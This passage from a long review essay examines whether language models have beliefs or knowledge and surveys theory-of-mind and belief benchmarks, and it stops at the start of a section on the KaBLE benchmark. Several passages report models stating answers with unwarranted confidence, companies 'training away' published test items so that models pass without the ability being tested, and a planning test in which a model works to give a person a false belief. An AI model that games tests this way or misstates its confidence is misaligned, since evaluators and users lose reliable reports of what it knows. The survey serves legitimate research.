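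Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. They mainly measured how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while those for weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the best models also stayed accurate when the researchers had fitted the formula to other subjects and other ways of posing the decision.

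Some of the questions differed only in wording. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above 33%, told that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone maximising the expected result would say yes above the same degree of belief each time. Weaker models often needed more certainty to take the bet, while the strongest model showed little of this difference. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief but convert them into answers inconsistently. They point out that people's answers also depend on how a question is framed.

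A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A kidney-risk calculator attached to a decision rule would also be predictable from a single number. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies to such cases that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. We can explain the calculator by its formula, but nobody can yet explain a large model that way. This distinction is sensible, but it seems to make the model's beliefs depend partly on how little we understand about it.

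It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the trained network or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which passage the model had written. The trained network therefore has some fairly stable tendencies, but two conversations that start with the same evidence can end in different beliefs.

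### Why representing is not yet believing

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that even if a model contains representations of the world, these may not be beliefs. We can learn which animals passed by from their tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know. Even a mind can represent something without believing it. A person who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one, but she does if she believes it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false.

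Hofweber and colleagues then consider a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. Its internal states work as they should if they help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. A simple but false picture of the world might let the model predict its training text most efficiently, and by the standard of prediction that picture would have no defect. They conclude that a pretrained model generally has no beliefs, even if its picture of the world happens to be true.

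Further training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers and developers adjust the model accordingly, being true becomes part of the function of its internal states, which can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have the same effect if what it shows influences the model's states as perception influences ours. They think training on text that developers had selected for being true could also do this, but text that was true by accident would not be enough. They have a doubt about the raters, who can reward only what they believe is true. If all the raters share a mistake, a model that repeats it still meets the standard set by its training.

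Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a related argument, that models cannot know anything because they only predict text. They reply that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal, as people sometimes do even though natural selection favours reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth is not the same as having truth as one's standard, but they would then need to explain how human beliefs got that standard from natural selection. The philosopher Fred Dretske offers one kind of explanation, using the example of some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them, and have the function of indicating direction because that helps the bacteria survive. By the same reasoning, part of a pretrained model could have the function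 of representing what is true because that helps the model predict text. If so, the line between pretrained and further-trained models is less sharp than Hofweber and colleagues suggest.

The standard matters because it determines what counts as a fault. Contradictory beliefs can make a person irrational, but that charge doesn't apply to something without beliefs, such as a toaster. Developers train models on text that contradicts itself, so a pretrained model that gives contradictory answers may simply have learned that text well. The same contradictions would be a failure in a model meant to give true answers.

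Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. They define a model's confidence in a claim p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability the model gives to affirmative replies to "Is it the case that p?" and ds(p) is the total for negative ones. If a model gives 0.6 to versions of yes, 0.2 to versions of no and 0.2 to evasive replies, its confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Nothing in the definition stops a model from having 70% confidence in a claim and also 70% in its negation. That would be bad for accuracy however the facts turn out. A common penalty, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The incoherent model scores 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whichever claim is true, while a model with 50% confidence in each scores 0.50. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be consistent, just as a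 person does. (The definition assumes that the model answers sincerely, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would not work for one that had learned to lie.)

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when researchers should call a model's internal state a belief. They imagine that researchers have a candidate state and a decoder, a program that reads "true" or "false" from it. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

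*Accuracy* requires the decoder to label as true most of the truths that the model should have learned, such as the one about Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein apply this only to settled matters. Similarly, someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language would start with statements about whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy.

*Coherence* requires the decoder's readings to be logically consistent. If it reads "true" for "Paris is in France", it should read "false" for "Paris is not in France". If it also reads "true" for "Proust was a French author", it should read "true" for the two sentences joined by "and", in either order.

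*Uniformity* requires the same decoder to work across subjects. If a decoder works for the Paris sentence but not for "Seven is larger than two", researchers cannot rely on it for subjects they have not tested.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it answers. If researchers alter the state so that it marks the Paris sentence as false, the model should become less likely to answer "true" when asked about Paris.

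None of these criteria is enough alone. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to check online, so a decoder that is accurate on such sentences may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier tests by Herrmann and Levinstein, decoders scored over 80% on plain statements of common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when negated sentences were added. Coherence doesn't rule out the alternatives either, because what most Westerners believe may be about as consistent as what is true. A state that tracked whether a sentence was grammatical could be uniform across subjects, and a state that made replies more formal would affect the output, but neither would track truth.

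A state that only tracked what experts generally accept might meet all four criteria on every sentence researchers would think to use, because they choose sentences whose truth is settled. To distinguish it from a belief, they would need questions on which the experts are wrong and the model has reason to know better.

People fail some of these criteria too. Herrmann and Levinstein say that human beliefs are coherent enough for the concept to be useful, but not perfectly coherent, so a few contradictions cannot disqualify a model. The uniformity criterion requires a model to store all truths in the same way, but people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without access to each other's brains and without requiring this of them. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, because without it researchers could not identify a model's beliefs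 on new subjects. That is a good reason to want uniformity when measuring beliefs, but not to conclude that a model without it believes nothing. They accept that a model that tracked the truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense.

They looked inside the models because behaviour seemed to offer little evidence. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but a model cannot receive the money and may not want it. Smolin and Wilder's results make this less of an obstacle, since capable models gave orderly answers without payment. The two methods could still disagree if a model behaved coherently but no decoder worked across subjects. An interpretationist would then go by the behaviour, while a representationalist would look for a better decoder before deciding.

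### Knowledge, and a model that is right 98% of the time

Philosophers long tried to define knowledge as justified true belief, but *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he is right by luck, so he does not know it.

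Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Some require a person to have access to her reasons, so that she could in principle say why she believes what she does. For reliabilists, justification depends on how the belief was formed. Alvin Goldman formulated the best-known version of this view in 1979 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*). In the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, someone knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced the belief (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilism*).

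A hypothetical model correctly answers 98% of questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together, but it cannot trace any answer to its source. If a user asks for a source, it gives a plausible one that may not exist.

If justification requires access to reasons, the model seems to lack justification, so its correct answers are not knowledge. But people can also struggle to meet this standard. Most of us cannot say where we learned that antibiotics do not work against viruses, yet we would still claim to know it. A defender of the standard might reply that we can give a general reason, such as having learned it from sources we trust. Somebody could also give the model a general reason by telling it about its 98% record.

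A reliabilist would be more generous and say that the model, if it has beliefs at all, knows all or most of the 980 answers it got right out of 1,000. The difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable. Suppose that 90% of the questions are about common medicines, on which the model is always right, and 10% are about rare ones, on which it is right 80% of the time, so its overall score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%. A correct answer about a rare medicine could then be described as the product of a process that is 98% reliable or of one that is 80% reliable. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this "generality problem" among the three most important objections to Goldman's theory. The 80% figure is clearly more useful to a patient taking a rare medicine.

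Some reliabilists consider whether a method works across all its applications (global reliability), and others consider whether the person would still have been right if the situation had been slightly different (local reliability). Goldman's 1986 theory of knowledge combined both. Rephrasing a question changes the situation slightly, so if a model's answer about a particular pair of medicines reverses when the user rephrases the question, the model fails the local requirement for that pair, however well it scores overall.

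Rabinowitz also discusses an objection about clairvoyance. Many people would hesitate to call a clairvoyant's beliefs justified even if her powers were reliable. The medical model is in a similar position before anyone has measured its accuracy. Measuring it gives users a reason to trust the answers, but the model has that reason only if someone gives it the result.

The model can also be right by luck, as Smith was. It might confuse a medicine with a similarly named one that is unsafe, and so answer "unsafe". If the first medicine is also unsafe, the answer is true and comes from a generally reliable system, but it would be odd to call it knowledge.

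A pharmacist who consults the model can be in a better position to know the answer than the model. She believes the answer, can cite the model's record on that kind of medicine, and can check its answers in cases where it is weak. She may come to know that two medicines are unsafe together from a system that knows nothing, just as people learn about wildlife from tracks in snow.

### The case that models cannot be knowers

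Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold that a language model cannot know anything, however well it scores on tests. They describe its output as a random walk from one token to the next. In their view, this process distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones. They list seven "fault lines" between models and people: grounding in perception, parsing of situations, lived experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and values. They conclude that models have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. The medical model would therefore know nothing even if it were right every time, because knowing something requires believing it.

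The random walk fairly describes how the text is produced, but not how the model arrives at the probabilities. A model might give "unsafe" a high probability because it has inferred that both medicines thin the blood. That inference would be real even though the software then chooses among tokens at random. Whether models make such inferences, or build anything like a causal model, is an empirical question that can't be answered by describing the sampling.

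Some of the fault lines also seem irrelevant to knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention the fear of death among the concerns that guide human judgement. A pharmacist does not seem to need this fear to know that two medicines interact, though it may well be part of what makes her human. Requiring a machine to have it would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

The claim about metacognition is more relevant, because a system that cannot tell when it is guessing is a poor candidate for knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model's "I'm not sure" is only language and reflects no internal signal. Smolin and Wilder's experiment counts against a strong version of this claim. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so it was connected to what the model did elsewhere. But their test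 did not require the probability to match the facts well, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say the result shows only that the models' outputs are more orderly.

Their argument about users is stronger. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and they stress that it can persist even when the answers are accurate. A person who accepts a fluent answer without checking it has skipped the evaluation, even if the answer is right. But a reader could treat an encyclopedia the same way, so this point about readers does not show that the model lacks knowledge.

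### Judging the claim without judging the mind

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, agrees that models lack beliefs, but proposes treating their outputs as knowledge claims and asking whether the system had evidence to support the confidence of each claim. For example, if a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, we can say that the claim is unjustified without a theory of the model's mind.

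This is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, which statisticians call good calibration. But if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", the user never sees the 70% and is misled. DeVilling suggests comparing the two with a ratio,

Φ = expressed confidence / support from evidence,

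which should be close to 1. The medical model would do badly on rare medicines if it stated those answers as flatly as the others, and could improve by adding a warning, without becoming any more accurate. DeVilling concedes that nobody has a good way to measure the bottom half of the ratio. A claim can resemble the training text closely and still have little support.

DeVilling blames the overconfidence on training with human feedback, because raters prefer fluent and complete answers to "I don't know", and argues that this produces a system indifferent to truth. Hofweber and colleagues think the same kind of training can give a model truth as its standard. Both can be right about different cases, depending on what the raters reward. Raters who look up the facts push the model towards truth, while those who reward polished writing push it towards answers that read well. DeVilling's argument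 is conceptual and includes no new measurements of how often each happens.

One might object that a claim needs someone to make it. When a doctor asserts something, she commits herself to it and can be blamed if she had no grounds. A system without beliefs cannot commit itself to anything, so calling its output a "knowledge claim" uses a term that applies only to people. DeVilling could accept this and hold the developer or the pharmacist responsible instead, because the test of evidence would work just as well.

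However, the functional approach cannot show that the system knows anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, define an "epistemic AI agent" by what it does, whether or not it can form justified beliefs. They cite Goldman for the idea that a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding, provided the system reliably tracks the truth. But the standard reliabilist definition of knowledge also requires belief. Without that requirement, the definition describes a good instrument, which is often all a user needs.

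### Who knows a machine-checked theorem

A proof written in Lean comes with something close to a certificate of correctness, which a medical answer lacks. A checking program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, regardless of who wrote it or why. Alpöge and Claude produced such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if Claude had produced a thousand bad steps for every good one, the finished proof would be no worse, because the checker would have rejected the bad ones.

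So the justification does not depend on the prover's mind. A fluent but invalid step fails the check, which removes much of the worry about plausible language replacing evaluation. The reliabilist now has to measure Claude and the checker together, and that combined process can be extremely reliable even if Claude alone is not.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people have to confirm that this statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If a definition is wrong, a valid proof could establish something else. The statement is far shorter than the proof, so mathematicians can check it by reading it.

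Mathematicians who have done this, and have seen several checkers accept the proof, know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They believe it, a reliable process supports the belief, and they can state their reason, so the belief is justified on both views. But they don't understand why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's abandoned attempt at a readable version of the proof would take about twenty years to read full-time at ten minutes a page. Everyone else knows the result by testimony. As Marchal and colleagues note, nobody can master every subject, so people have always depended on experts for most of what they know.

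Whether Claude knows the theorem depends on whether it has beliefs, which is unsettled. If it does, it is still unclear which Claude knows the theorem. Claude had excellent evidence in the conversation where the checker's verdict appeared. In a new conversation, without a search tool or any record of the earlier one, the same network would have no access to that verdict and would probably answer that the hypothesis is still open. An agent that kept written notes, like the residents of Smallville, could carry the result from one conversation to the next. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, the best candidate for its belief would then be the sentence in its notes.

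## Experiments on tracking other people's beliefs

Researchers can test how well a model works out what other people believe, whether or not the model believes anything itself. In 2023 and 2024 they did this mostly with short stories, and drew opposite conclusions from very similar material.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a paper called *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*. For the 2024 journal version, he gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks and compared their scores with those of children in earlier studies. Some tasks resembled the Sally-Anne task, and others involved a container with a misleading label. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

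Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks do not measure theory of mind in people. A third possibility is that the tasks measure it in people but measure something else in models.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month that "trivial alterations" to the stories made models fail. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with human participants on a wider range of tasks. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

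Other groups got conflicting results. Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat adults at sixth-order inferences, which nest one person's thoughts inside another's, six levels deep. In tests by He and colleagues, models got worse with each extra level. Kim and colleagues found that models did poorly at following interactions in which people had different information, even with chain-of-thought reasoning. Hu and colleagues compare the whole exchange to the game Whac-a-Mole, because researchers respond to each new model with a new test.

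### The bag of popcorn

In the best-known example in this dispute, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate and that she would see popcorn if she opened it.

In the altered story, the bag is transparent plastic, with its contents explicitly described as visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can also see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn. Models that had answered correctly on the first story still said she would believe it contained chocolate.

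A sceptic can infer that the models did not solve the first story by working out what Sam knew. They may have learned only that when a story has a misleading label, somebody is usually misled. The altered story looks like a fair test, because tracking a person's beliefs includes noticing when she is not mistaken.

A defender of the models can reply that the test also measures their knowledge of transparent bags, which they have only read about. Keller and Eisenmann report a study that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn would help decide between these explanations. If the answer is no, the model has misunderstood the bag. If the answer is yes, but the model still predicts that she believes the bag contains chocolate, it has failed to connect what she sees with what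 she thinks, which is much closer to a failure of theory of mind.

Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did worse still. The stories were therefore not as easy for people as critics had assumed, and a few errors on such items do not show that someone lacks theory of mind. But people's difficulty doesn't fully explain the models' failure. The remaining gap could come from weaker tracking of beliefs or from some part of the task that is harder for models than for people, such as picturing the bag.

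### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu, Ullman and colleagues argue that both camps can be right because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. People infer mental states from what they see others do. A system matches human behaviour if it infers the same mental states from the same observations, and it matches the human computation if it also does so by the same kind of process.

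According to this diagnosis, most claims that language models can track other people's beliefs are based on GPT-4 giving the same answers as people, while most claims that they can't are based on altered stories that researchers wrote to show that the models reach those answers by a different method.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with an engineer who has heard of the mirror test for self-recognition and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but we need not conclude either that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. The same reasoning suggests a way to resolve Kosinski's dilemma.

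Some researchers want others to concentrate on computation, but psychologists do not agree on which computation people use to track beliefs. On one view, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use it to infer a person's belief from an action. On another, they imagine themselves making the other person's decision. On a third, they read mental states more directly from visible cues. Because nobody has identified the human process, it is hard to test whether a model matches it. A model might also predict people's beliefs very well by a different but equally general method, and dismissing it because its method differs from ours would be mechanistic chauvinism.

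An altered story is still a test of behaviour. A model's failure on one directly shows only that its answers match people's over a narrower range than its first score suggested. That is a good reason to distrust the first score, regardless of how people's minds work.

### Misleading passes and misleading failures

A model can answer correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs, for example because a company trained it on the items that critics published. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". Similarly, a program that stores the answer to every multiplication problem it gets wrong will make fewer mistakes without learning to multiply. The story about the transparent bag has been public since 2023, so a correct answer from a newer model is weak evidence that it can track beliefs. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that nobody can update between tests, ideally ones that are openly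 available.

A model can also use shortcuts to pass these tests without tracking anyone's beliefs. In a multiple-choice test, the right option may share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. Other shortcuts come from general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

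Researchers write harder items to rule out such shortcuts, but these items often involve more characters, longer texts or some physical reasoning, and a model may fail because of these extra demands. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem. When they simplified false-belief tasks, they found signs that young children who fail the usual versions can track false beliefs.

Turning a puppet show into text creates a further problem, because a child watching puppets chooses what to pay attention to, while a reader assumes that the writer had a reason for including each sentence. Hu and colleagues imagine adding to the transparent-bag story that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Anyone watching the scene would take that for granted, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentions it and decide that Sam must be relying on the label.

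They give a similar example from an existing test. A hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as containing video. A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The official answer is that she believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" suggests somebody in the story will be confused. People may also pick up on this hint, though they may be better at ignoring it when they know they are taking a test.

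### How much of the human result language can explain

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used stories that guard against several of these problems. In one, David leaves wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word. In a matching version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer changes from the garage to the fridge. A model that always assumes the character is mistaken would get half of the stories wrong. The researchers also varied which place the text mentioned first and which last, producing 192 versions of 12 stories.

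They tested 41 models with public weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. For comparison they had answers from 613 people, each of whom had completed one story. They scored each model by

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. The log odds should be higher when David was out of the room, and in 14 of the 41 models they reliably were. The best models favoured the right word 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%. People were right 82.7% of the time, so a critic who expects a perfect score is asking for more than people manage.

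Trott and colleagues tested how much of the human result could come from patterns in language alone. If those patterns explained all of it, a model's log odds would predict people's answers, and knowing whether David had seen the move would not improve the prediction. It improved the prediction for all 41 models. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across items. What David had seen also affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

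Wording had a smaller effect. People chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", perhaps because saying that somebody "thinks" something hints that it is false. Most of the models showed the same tendency, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Experience with language could therefore explain how people react to "thinks", but what these models learned from language does not fully explain how people react to what David saw.

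These models were fairly small, and they had to produce the next word immediately. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, though seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did no better than the best of the original 41. The study estimates what one kind of training on text produces, but it doesn't set a limit on what a model can do when it can reason before answering.

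### An unusual order of difficulty

False-belief stories cover only part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turned 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. It tested 22 models, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. The models had to reply with a single letter, and each question was asked five times with the options in different orders. Llama 2 models scored around 50% overall, while the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

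Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language fell between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person perceives, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators had agreed with one another on all of these questions.

Children usually learn that seeing something leads to knowing it before they understand that people can hide their feelings. GPT-5.1 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 62% on a task about seeing and knowing and 96% on one about hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues take such reversals to mean that models have a "simulated" theory of mind, which comes from patterns in text. The reversals are good evidence that models acquired their abilities differently from children, but abilities acquired differently can still be real. The reversals also mean that testers can't assume a model that passes a late-developing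 task would pass the earlier ones, as psychologists usually can with a child.

The very low perception scores should be read with some caution. The models had no room to reason before answering, and at least one of the tasks had little variety. The researchers wrote only five sets of examples for the task on imagining a scene from someone else's position and produced the rest by swapping in new nouns, so a model that misread one scene would probably fail every copy. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the benchmark's questions before taking the test.

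### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

When a child says that Sally will look in the basket, psychologists assume that the child would also use this knowledge when playing with Sally. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks rely on the same assumption for models, which may not be consistent enough to justify it. They distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to them).

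They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A player who notices that the partner always plays rock should play paper from then on. Separately, they asked the models to predict the partner's next move. They measured play by the average regret per round,

regret = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the model earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player has a regret of 0 and one who chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The last column shows what the regret would have been if the player had always made the best reply to its own predictions.

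| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, played slightly better than the learning program, although more than a third of its predictions were wrong. The DeepSeek model's regret rose to 0.91 in this game when its partners responded to its moves.

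A prediction score is a poor guide to how these models will behave, but the gap between prediction and behavior does not necessarily reflect a failure to understand others. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so that it had nothing left to predict, its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the learning program. They attribute much of this to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of rounds and payoffs, which Hu and colleagues would count as an auxiliary demand.

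Riemer and colleagues recommend an interactive test that scores predictions and actions separately. It should use games in which the best way to play with one partner is a bad way to play with another. They suggest simple games of this kind, as well as Codenames and Hanabi.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made the comparison more directly by turning false-belief stories into planning problems. The model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. It can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, so it might let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him away and then move the machine. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal is achieved and asked the model what each person believed. The table gives the results for the four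 stronger models on the 440 goals that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score of the four models on the questions but by far the highest when it had to act. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 problems on which it got a question wrong. Slater and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better suited to tasks in that format. A ranking based only on the questions would have misled anyone choosing among these models for use as agents.

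GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. They had first passed two easy problems, and they used a mouse to move people and objects on a screen. GPT-5's success rate varied more than the participants' did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on associations with particular words, while people use one general ability. The evidence for this is weak because there were only five settings with 120 goals each, and chance alone could produce much of GPT-5's variation.

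### People and models in two games of strategy

In August 2026, Sohail and colleagues published a comparison of 251 people with 2,099 runs of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, collected between August and October 2025. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned the employee's habits and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations.

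People earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371, but it earned 0.556 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The same instruction also helped Gemini, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so accurate prediction cannot have been the reason. The instruction may have broken a habit of repeating the same choice, since GPT-4.1 changed its choice in only 4% of rounds without it and in 70% with it.

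The second game was rock, paper, scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest did not try to anticipate the player, and the most sophisticated allowed for the player anticipating it. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also scored above the human average against all three. However, the models were given a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. GPT-5 plays this game well, but nobody knows whether it would still outscore people who had the same list and no time limit.

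Sohail and colleagues also tried to infer the computation behind each player's choices by writing several possible strategies as equations and checking which best fitted the player's moves. In the inspection game, the strategy that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was to learn the employer's habits while allowing for one's own influence on the employer. In rock, paper, scissors, the best-fitting strategy for people differed from the one for GPT-5.

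Fitting candidate strategies goes further than comparing scores, but the best-fitting candidate can still be a bad description. The strategy that best fitted DeepSeek in the inspection game predicted that the model would work in 66% of rounds, but it worked in about 1%. For GPT-5, the best-fitting strategy came close on how often the model worked and what it earned, but predicted that it would change its choice in 43% of rounds, when it did so in 53%. The paper concludes that showing that people and models use equivalent computations remains difficult.

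### Recognising one's own ignorance

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 with a text game that also measures whether they can tell what they themselves do not know. The player has one teammate and reads about people putting objects into containers and entering or leaving a room. The player can then ask someone what is in a container or tell someone, either of which loses half a point, or pass without losing anything. Somebody then has to name the container's contents, and a right answer earns that person's team a point. Telling a teammate who already knows the contents wastes half a point, but telling one who did not see them swapped is worthwhile.

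When they had to choose immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging its own knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, you leave while the others stay, and you will have to say what is in the box. The right move is to ask your teammate, because someone may have swapped the apple after you left. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer immediately, but asked the teammate when it could reason first. With reasoning, several recent models also reached human level at judging their own knowledge.

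The human level comes from ten people Ackerman recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, and he uses their results only to confirm that the game is playable. The newest models he tested are from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. None of the 2026 studies described here covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

Ackerman ran several checks on the models that had to answer immediately. Those that could track a teammate's beliefs scored about the same when he added irrelevant events to the story, but lower when he added more changes in who knew what. This suggests that they were following the characters' knowledge rather than just reacting to surface features of the text. He also replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The more capable models' average on the self-knowledge task then rose from 53% to 92%, so they had understood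 the rules.

In another check, Ackerman kept the original stories but asked six of these models direct questions. They correctly identified a mistaken teammate's belief 99.7% of the time, equivalent to a nearly perfect score on the Sally-Anne question. Yet in the game, the more capable models averaged only 64% when they had to decide whether a teammate's belief was true or false and act accordingly. When asked directly whether they knew for certain what was in a container, the six models were right only 61.5% of the time.

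It is less clear that the problem lies in how models represent themselves. The story describes any swap that a teammate misses, but it cannot describe one that the player might have missed, because the player was outside. A model that assumes, as readers of fiction usually do, that nothing important happens unless the narrator mentions it would do well on questions about the teammate and badly on questions about itself. The rules do say that players outside the room will not hear about such changes, and the human players coped. But the list that raised the models' scores also included a reminder that things can happen while you are out of the room, which is the point they had been missing. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write a story in which the player and the teammate leave together while others stay behind, then ask whether each of them knows for certain what is in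 the box. A model that answered "no" for the teammate and "yes" for itself would have a problem specific to judging its own knowledge.

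## Experiments on telling belief, knowledge and fact apart

In the false-belief stories, a model has to work out what Sally or Sam believes. The KaBLE benchmark removes that step by stating the belief. In its central question, a user says she believes something and then asks the model whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes whether or not the belief is true, but several well-known models often answered no when it was false.

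### The questions and the answer key

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built KaBLE from 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, on ten subjects such as history and medicine. Dolan (2025) explains in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the researchers checked the true sentences against sources such as Britannica and NASA, then changed details to produce the false ones. They put every sentence into 13 question templates, making 13,000 questions, which the model answers with Yes, No or Undeterminable. The table shows seven of the templates, with p standing for the sentence.

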